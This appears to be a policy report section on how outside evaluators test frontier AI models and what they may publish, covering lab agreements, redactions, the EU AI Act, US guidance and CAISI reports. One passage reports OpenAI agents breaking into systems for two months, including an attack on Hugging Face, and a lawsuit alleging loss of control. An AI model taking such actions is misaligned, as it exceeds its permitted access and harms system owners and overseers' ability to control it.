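Later agreements gave evaluators more freedom in some respects. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, including what access they did not get. The terms Anthropic then agreed with METR are slightly narrower, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, because they let the company ask for redactions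 in categories fixed in advance, such as user data, legal matters and model architecture. Other evaluators will fall into three tiers that differ in access and in whether they need permission to publish.

Under the terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted in the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

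| Agreement | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public fact about itself, or its whole participation | Control of the conclusions, and the right to flag important redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | The right to publish without approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | The right to say how these limits weaken its conclusions |
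| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Results about public models |

A rule against redactions made to hide bad news is good but hard to enforce when the same sentence is both confidential and embarrassing. A narrow list of permitted redactions is easier to enforce, but even a permitted redaction can remove the most important evidence. METR recently reported that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, based on a long investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers couldn't fully check those conclusions.

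### The commercial case for secrecy

Developers spend heavily on training, but a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training a cheaper model on its answers. The cheaper model learns more if it is also trained on the original's written reasoning. Full transcripts let outsiders rescore a test, but they also help rivals copy the model.

Developers who publish their training data could also infringe copyright and expose personal information. Publishing a model's answers can do the same on a smaller scale. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model output personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. An evaluator who published the full record of such an attack would disclose someone's private details or a company's property.

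Prepublication review also helps correct mistakes. An outsider who has spent a few days with an unfamiliar system will misunderstand some of it, and the company's engineers are the most likely to notice. Companies' comments improved METR's draft of the risk report.

The best practical argument against making evaluators publish everything they see is that companies can refuse access. The industry's position, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), is that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims "where appropriate", which lets the developer decide when they are appropriate. Britain's AISI has no power to demand a model. If a law required full publication, a company could stop showing evaluators anything, and the public would learn less than it does now. This is a strong argument against a publication rule that binds only evaluators,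 but it doesn't work against one that also makes developers submit to testing.

### How dependence on access affects the test

A company that can refuse evaluators access can also set the conditions for it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says, "The companies can almost dictate terms to them." NPR interviewed evaluators and researchers in September and found no common standard for how evaluators work with companies or what their reports must include.

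Time limits are the clearest example. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Rushed evaluators will find fewer problems, so they will have fewer to publish even without a nondisclosure agreement. Readers know that SecureBio got four days only because AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions, and this kind of disclosure is one of the easier improvements to make.

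Companies can also decide which events an evaluator may study. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents were breaking into systems for two months before anyone noticed, but OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. METR published 91 pages about that week. For the other weeks, the public has OpenAI's own 38-page report, which covers the full two months in less depth. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can compel a company to hand over records, which METR could not do.

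Some of the dependence is personal or financial. METR disclosed that it uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their staff. Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic from inside, also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict. Such ties are hard to avoid because the people with the right expertise have mostly worked with one another already, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR.

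None of this shows that any evaluator has hidden a danger to please a company, and METR's findings about OpenAI and Anthropic were uncomfortable for both. Bias is more likely to affect what evaluators test, how long they test it and how much detail they report. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point to a wider problem in which companies that make and sell AI help design the evaluations, then use them as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

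### What benchmark developers told researchers

People who write safety benchmarks see company secrecy differently, because they can't tell what happens to their tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

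The interviewees hoped that safety benchmarks would let people compare companies and hold them to account. Those in industry said they evaluated safety using red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks, and adapted the tests as the product changed. One interviewee had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know if anyone had adopted it. He had meant to maintain it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. He thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign".

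Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot understand how companies evaluate safety in practice because industry testing is opaque. They want companies to publish at least a general description of their internal methods, and suggest that a body such as NIST collect feedback for benchmark makers.

Li and colleagues interviewed only five people, recruited mostly through their own contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. The interviews are good evidence that some companies rely on internal tests, but the claim that companies rarely share those tests rests more on earlier research that the paper cites. None of the five listed cyberattacks or weapons as a focus, and companies do publish some results from outside evaluators in those areas. Still, the finding matters for any rule on openness, because a government could make every public benchmark fully reproducible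 and learn little about the tests that companies use to decide on a release.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports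 that, according to their joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". In its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gives no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the newsletter post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three researchers allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

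Both sides therefore agree that communication with outsiders was part of the dispute. They disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers shared, and the researchers say it never told them either.

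A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and to say little about it. But whether or not a dismissal was justified, employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably tell the next evaluator less. US trade secret law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but that doesn't cover reports to an evaluator such as METR. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details, which is consistent with the complaint being either true or exaggerated.

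OpenAI's terms with Apollo, signed the following month, are clearer but restrictive. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects and authorises, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This stops a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also means that if an employee contradicts the company, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

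### The EU's confidentiality duty

Contracts bind evaluators that work with companies voluntarily, while public authorities in the European Union have a legal duty of confidentiality. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, the national authorities that enforce the Act, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying it to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. In particular, they must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The duty would also cover outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model.

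The duty doesn't apply where EU trade secret law permits disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. It also doesn't affect the authorities' duties to exchange information and issue warnings. So an authority can announce that a model is dangerous, and it can probably describe its own test method, since it didn't get that from the company. Publishing the transcripts is much harder to justify, because they may show how the company's safeguards work.

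Article 78 also tells authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete the data once they no longer need them for their original purpose. This sensibly protects companies, but it makes results harder to check later. If an authority deletes its transcripts when a case closes, even a reviewer with full clearance can't rescore them. An authority could reduce this problem by treating independent review as part of the original purpose, and by publishing the aggregate scores and a hash of the transcripts before it deletes anything. The Act doesn't define "confidential business information", so the courts may have to decide whether a company's own score could count as such.

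### The White House Accord and its auditors

The United States has so far relied on voluntary pledges. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose their auditors, and probably settle the terms of access, a month before those standards are due.

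NPR's account of the Accord and Reuters' account of the deadlines mention no duty to publish the auditors' findings. Publication appears to depend on each company's contract, and the contracts differ. OpenAI ties its November agreements with four evaluators to the Accord and says that public reporting from such assessments gives people a clearer view of how companies manage risk, ITPro reports. But one of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish only what it learns along the way. A company could probably keep its promise under the Accord by hiring an auditor whose report stays private.

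### Access, evidence and levels of assurance

These agreements give evaluators far more access than they had a year or two ago. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Access gives evaluators an opportunity to find things out. They produce evidence when they run a test that could have gone badly for the company and report enough for others to judge the result. Companies may get some credit for announcing access even if evaluators do neither.

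AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Google's model in a secure enclave, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels that would help readers judge how much an audit could have found. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At Level 4, the auditor checks continuously and can expect to catch a company that tries to deceive it. AVERI calls this level "treaty-grade", meaning reliable enough for states to base an agreement on it. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, expects insurers and large customers to demand audits even if governments don't.

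Publishing the level beside an audit's conclusion would help readers judge that conclusion. "We found no evidence of deception" means much more from an auditor who could search the company's records at will than from one who had four days and a chat interface. A level describes how well the auditor could check the company, but the public may still have little means of checking the auditor, because even a Level 4 audit could end in a one-page statement. Evaluators would also need to publish their redaction categories, their time on the job and any refusals, much as AEF-1 already calls for them to disclose their working conditions.

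From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. AVERI endorsed the bill. Developers will hire their own auditors, and a summary can omit a lot, but they won't be able to withdraw quietly when an audit goes badly.

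## International standards and laws on open evaluation

Illinois's audit law, like most laws in this area, binds the companies that develop AI. The bodies that test AI mostly work under unenforced guidance from their own governments.

### The Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI or study how to test it. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a shift in the Network's work towards the science of evaluation.

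In February 2026 the members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. They agreed that evaluations should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable", and that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. But they left open what evaluators should share. They thought this was mainly a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where a full account could help someone reproduce the ability, and less so for public benchmarks.

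In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, and limited it to automated tests that already exist. Red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of AI agents are outside its scope, although the members think that many of the practices suit agents too. On openness, the Network advises evaluators to do the following:

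- Code: number each version of a test, record the exact version behind each result, and write documentation that helps outside reviewers.
- Settings: record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the temperature, say whether safeguards were on, and note every change made while tuning the test.
- Transcripts: keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded its answers.
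- Results: give the margin of error, the reasoning effort (how long the model was set to think), and any sign that the model suspected a test.
- Questions: consider keeping the questions or the answers private to reduce contamination.

Most of this advice is about keeping records. The Network recommends that evaluators report a few items alongside their scores, but never asks them to publish their logs or code. It warns that badly organised runs can produce "conclusions that cannot be properly verified by third parties". Well-organised logs do not solve this problem if third parties cannot see them.

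The Network advises evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model to do so on one part of the benchmark and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With a 500-question benchmark, the published score might then come from only 100 questions. If that score were near 50%, its standard error would be about 5 points, compared with about 2 for the full set. Someone who reran all 500 questions could easily get a different number without either side making a mistake. The Network tells evaluators to document the split, but outsiders who want to check the score need to see that document.

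The glossary also defines preregistration as approving the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator gets access to the model, and calls it best practice. The main text never mentions preregistration.

### Canada's answer and America's draft

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's innovation department (ISED), argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpreting the result, and any conflicts of interest.

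The post also explains how much information readers lose when a score comes without a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

On what to withhold, the institute names three kinds of material and suggests what to publish in their place:

| Material | Reason to withhold it | What outsiders can still have |
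|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | They could help an attacker | How the evaluator made and checked the dataset, a description of its contents, and possibly invented examples |
| Methods that defeat a model's safeguards | They would work as a set of instructions | A general description of the data and the setup |
| Ordinary test questions | Developers could train on them | Part of the set, though the institute thinks evaluators must hold back a large proportion |

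The institute's document is more useful than the Network's because it separates the reasons for secrecy and distinguishes three audiences. The public gets the least detail, trusted bodies such as governments get more, and the developer may need everything about its own model's weaknesses. The institute also wants evaluators to state how they calculated a score, which can mean releasing the code, and to identify any model that graded the answers and the prompt it received. Evaluators disagree about this, and MLCommons kept those details of its judge secret to stop developers tuning their models to it.

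The institute suggests that the Network's members could keep held-out questions and receive reports of successful jailbreaks. Government institutes are sensible custodians, but they also publish their own results, which need checking, and members could do this for each other. Several already use AISI's Inspect software, so Canada could rescore a sample of AISI's transcripts fairly easily. The Network's guidance doesn't ask members to do this.

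NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the United States, gives voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's July document still cited it as an initial public draft. CAISI said that it didn't plan to publish the comments it received, but some commenters published their own. One of them, the university research group Princeton SAGE, urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of testing alongside accuracy.

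NIST has kept writing guidance since then, including its draft on measuring uplift. In July it issued a draft of Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the security agencies NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The ninth is to notify the government of an incident and the tenth is to share information publicly.

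### Whom each instrument binds

Governments have also written broader rules that touch on evaluation. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on Open Science in 2021. The EU has the AI Act and the grant agreements of Horizon Europe, the research programme that followed Horizon 2020. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order called Restoring Gold Standard Science in May 2025. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

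| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must share | Main exceptions | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance, 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; it advises evaluators to keep logs and report some settings | Private questions | Nothing |
| Canadian post, 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; it proposes five minimum disclosures | Hazardous data, jailbreak methods, questions at risk of contamination | Nothing |
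| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Nobody | Nothing; it suggests how to report results | Follow from its voluntary status | Nothing |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Nobody in law, though member states report on progress | It asks states to promote open publications, data and source code | Security, privacy, confidentiality, intellectual property and others | Nothing beyond embarrassment |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Developers | Documents for regulators and for companies building on the model; a public summary of training content | Some open-source models; research before release | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
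| Horizon Europe grants | Organisations that accept the money | Publications, and research data by default | Commercial interests, security, privacy | The funder can reduce the grant |
| US gold standard order, 2025 | Federal agencies | Data, analyses and source code behind influential scientific information | National security, personal data, confidential business information | The agency deals with it internally |
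| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Nobody who tests or builds AI | Nothing; it makes open technology a topic of discussion | Military AI is outside its scope | Nothing |

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science has the broadest idea of openness. It counts software and source code as scientific knowledge, along with papers and data, and says that restrictions on access must be proportionate and justified. Acceptable reasons include human rights, national security, confidentiality, privacy, intellectual property, secret indigenous knowledge and the protection of endangered species. They don't include contamination, because in 2021 few people worried that models would be trained on published test questions. An evaluator that withholds harmless questions only to prevent such training would have to argue that "confidentiality" covers this. That argument could succeed, but the Recommendation was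 written for data that stay useful after publication.

UNESCO member states report every four years on how they are putting its Recommendation on Open Science into practice. The United States, whose government runs CAISSI, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, after which it would no longer take part in even this limited reporting.

### The EU's rules for developers and researchers

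Since August 2025, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also help companies that build on the model understand it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

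The training summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires developers to make public. The Commission's template asks only for a general description, with the main datasets and the web domains the developer copied from most, which is too little detail to check for contamination. For example, a summary might show that a developer collected pages from GitHub, but not whether they included the Django fix that became a SWE-bench question.

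Open-source developers don't have to prepare the documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they also can't charge for the model, and a licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify. They don't have to release the training data.

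Under the exemption, a developer can publish its model's weights instead of a record of its tests. This is only partly reasonable. Anyone can run new tests on the weights, which is better than reading a document, but nobody can reconstruct the developer's own scores without its prompts, code and settings. Legislators who cared about checking evaluations would have kept the requirement to document the tests, which takes little work for a developer that has already run them.

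The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must also evaluate the model with standard methods, try to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Network notes that an appendix to the Code requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and two kinds of validity. Developers who sign the Code also promise to publish summaries of their risk reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator gets the full reports, but the Act's confidentiality duty limits what it can share.

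These provisions do not require outside evaluators to publish anything. The Commission can test a model under the Act, or appoint experts to do so, without having to publish a transcript.

A university team that builds a benchmark with a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is bound by contract to make its peer-reviewed papers free to read immediately, write a data management plan, and deposit the data in a trusted repository. The data should be open unless the team can justify closing them, for example to protect commercial plans, security or personal information. The rules for code are weaker. The team must give information about any software needed to validate a paper's conclusions, but it doesn't always have to share the software itself.

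These funding conditions are probably the best existing model for evaluators because they include a penalty for violations and specify their exceptions. The exceptions also let a team keep its test questions secret if it explains why in the plan. But the conditions don't apply to AISI or METR, which get their funding elsewhere.

### The US gold standard order

The American order is the only one of these instruments that binds a government evaluator directly. It requires agencies' science to be reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty, among other things. When an agency produces information that it expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions, it must publish the underlying data, analyses and models, including the models' source code. "Models" here means the agency's own calculations, such as a forecast of pollution, so the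 order would not require CAISI to release the weights of a company's AI model.

The order covers CAISSI because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI's reports on Chinese AI seem to count as influential, since Congress and companies use them to decide how worried to be. On a natural reading of the order, CAISSI should publish the scores for each question and the program that combined them into its headline estimates. The exceptions for national security and business confidentiality could cover much of the other material, and the agency only has to do what is "practicable".

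Enforcement of the order is weak. The head of each agency appoints an official to handle alleged violations, and the order gives outsiders no right to sue. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter opposing it, partly because political appointees would decide what counts as sound science. An official with that power could demand more disclosure from CAISI, or use "uncertainty" as a reason to suppress an unwelcome finding.

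Two NIST pages use the order's vocabulary, but neither commits CAISSI to publishing its transcripts or code. One says that good evaluation practice will "advance gold-standard science". The other, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), promises to seek international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

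### Open models at the United Nations

Governments at the UN have been more interested in open technology than in open testing. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they described open-source software, open data and open AI models as digital public goods. During the 2025 negotiations on the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, the fourth revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, listed "the development of open-source software, open data, and open AI models" as the last of seven themes for the Dialogue. The General Assembly kept the theme when it adopted resolution 79/325 that August.

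The first annual Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The draft had provided for up to two days of talks and a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Because such a summary only records what people said, a government could praise open models in Geneva without taking on any new duty.

Even if the theme were binding, it would cover only the development of open models and data. Another theme covers the transparency and accountability of AI systems but not of the bodies that test them, so an evaluator could keep its methods secret without violating either theme. Evaluators come into the Dialogue mostly through the UN Panel, which presents its assessment there and relies on published tests.

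### What governments want from openness

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports cross-border open-source communities and wider sharing of technical resources, and presents openness as a way to lower the cost of AI for other countries. This matches the practice of Chinese companies, which release the strongest open-weight models. But China is not in the Network, and the release of model weights does not indicate whether Chinese evaluators will publish their work.

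The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a less charitable explanation, calling the release of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate, state-backed strategy to expand global dependence. It finds that American businesses use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also finds that the United States has no competitive alternative, and recommends building one. The committee adds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is a fair warning, because evaluators can download a model without understanding it. The administration has its own view.

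The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight models, but leaves developers to decide whether to release their models. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes a mandate that includes assessing foreign models, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI may still measure accurately, but these national aims give readers more reason to want its data.

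The government has been less open about its own procedures. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. By August, the White House had reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the tests but had not said what it contained, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, arguing that a "black-box" process would drive customers from American companies to Chinese open-weight models.

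The EU sets out its position on openness mostly in legislation. It imposes lighter duties on open-source developers unless their models are powerful, and it pays researchers to share their work. Both policies put security and commercial interests ahead of openness.

Developing countries mostly want access. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy concentrates on the data, computing power and skills that African countries lack. Open models help because a university can run one without a foreign company's permission. Open tests would help too. The Network's members agree that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them. A team in Nairobi would need to see a safety test's questions to translate them into Swahili and check whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Kenya is the Network's only African member,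 so most African institutes wouldn't be among the trusted bodies that the Canadian institute has in mind.

### Has voluntary guidance changed what evaluators publish?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, is a good test of the guidance in practice. CAISSI, then still using the name CAISI, published it in July 2026, the same month as the Network's guidance and half a year after its own draft of NIST AI 800-2.

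CAISI's evaluation of Z.ai's model discloses a lot by the standards of the field. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It used a compressed version of the model, said that Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its users, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check for errors. It gave token budgets for the main agent tests, standard errors for the scores, and the safeguard settings. It published its mathematics prompt and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also warned that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those others report, and suggested a reason. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, because the model is also available.

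The gaps are in the things that would let someone check the rest:

- It does not mention any release of transcripts or evaluation code, or give the exact version of the code.
- For most benchmarks, it does not say how many attempts the model had at each question.
- Four of its tests are private, covering software engineering, hijacked agents, and safeguards in cyber and biology.
- It describes Z.ai's finances but not CAISI's own mandate or interests, which the Canadian post would count as a minimum disclosure.

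The title page is also dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Either somebody revised the report without saying so or one of the dates is wrong. The Network advises evaluators to number versions of their tests, and reports would benefit from version numbers too.

The most important result is from PortBench, CAISI's private benchmark for translating programs between languages. GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, so the odds of success were about five times higher for GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 81.0% and 75.3%, and the odds were about 1.4 times higher. Contamination would predict this difference, but outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.2 trained on the public questions or is just worse at this kind of task.

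CAISI combines such results into one estimate of ability, using a formula from the study of human exams:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty, *p* is the chance of success, and σ is a curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. The formula assumes that each model has a single ability, so the ratio of the odds between two models should be the same on every question. Averaging over easy and hard questions distorts that ratio, and PortBench scores count partial success, but 1.4 and 5 are still far apart. The overall lag behind American models must therefore depend on which benchmarks CAISI includes and how many questions each one has. CAISI fitted the formula to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. If it published the table of scores without the questions, anyone could refit the formula without the private tests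 and see how much the lag changed. Publishing the table would reveal nothing that a developer could train on or an attacker could use, and it is close to what the gold standard order seems to require.

The same problem had already caused a dispute. In May 2026 CAISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which showed a fairly constant gap, and remarked that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's estimate could be the more accurate one, but readers could not fully check it because it relied partly on private tests.

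A second report shows how hard it is to compare results without the records. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint study of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It included ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives GLM-5.2's score in that study as 24.4%. The report dated 8 July had put it at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second score has a similar error, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The two studies may have used different settings or counted partial successes differently, and the logs would show whether they did.

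In the same study, the institutes ran Kimi K3 ten times on a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the attack once and averaged 17 of the 32 steps. These disclosures are useful because readers can see how rarely the model succeeds, but readers learn little about what it did between steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Checking that the booking is correct can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

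CAISI's good practices are hard to credit to the guidance. NIST wrote in February that the Network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, so the guidance partly describes what CAISI already did. The GLM-5.2 report also refers readers to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek for descriptions of older benchmarks, which suggests that CAISI's report format predates the guidance. Writing the practices down may help new evaluators, the intended readers, and it gives critics a list to check any report against. But the guidance allowed CAISI to withhold most of what it left out.

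Guidance on how to report results also can't make an evaluator publish them. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out the following month, so either the ban was not total or it didn't cover Chinese models. A staff shortage may also explain some of the centre's later silence, since the Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If the government publishes only on Chinese models, though, the public would get a misleading picture of which models are dangerous, even if each report followed every practice in NIST AI 800-2.

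## What scientific advisory panels disclose about their own work

Ministers seldom read test reports one at a time. They rely on scientific advisory bodies to weigh those reports against everything else researchers know, and a panel that chooses its sources badly can mislead its readers even if every source is accurate. Most panels run no experiments, so a rule telling them to publish their data and code might seem to ask for nothing. But a panel makes many decisions on the way to a conclusion, and outsiders can check them only if they have these records:

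- The search: which databases the panel looked in, with which terms and up to what date, and its rules for keeping or dropping a source. Another team can repeat the search and see what the panel missed.
- The data behind its charts and averages, with any code that produced them.
- The comments of outside reviewers and the authors' replies, which show the objections the authors knew about.
- The way members settled disagreements: whether they voted, how many had to agree, and what the minority thought.
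- The members' interests, such as employers, shares, consultancies and research grants.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, publishes the review comments on its reports. In 2007 it wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the conservation group WWF. In 2010 the IPCC admitted that the evidence for the claim was poor. The published comments let outsiders see that reviewers had questioned the passage before it came out.

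### The UN Panel's first report

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gave the UN Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add thematic briefs. Secretary-General António Guterres picked the 40 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that he promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight".

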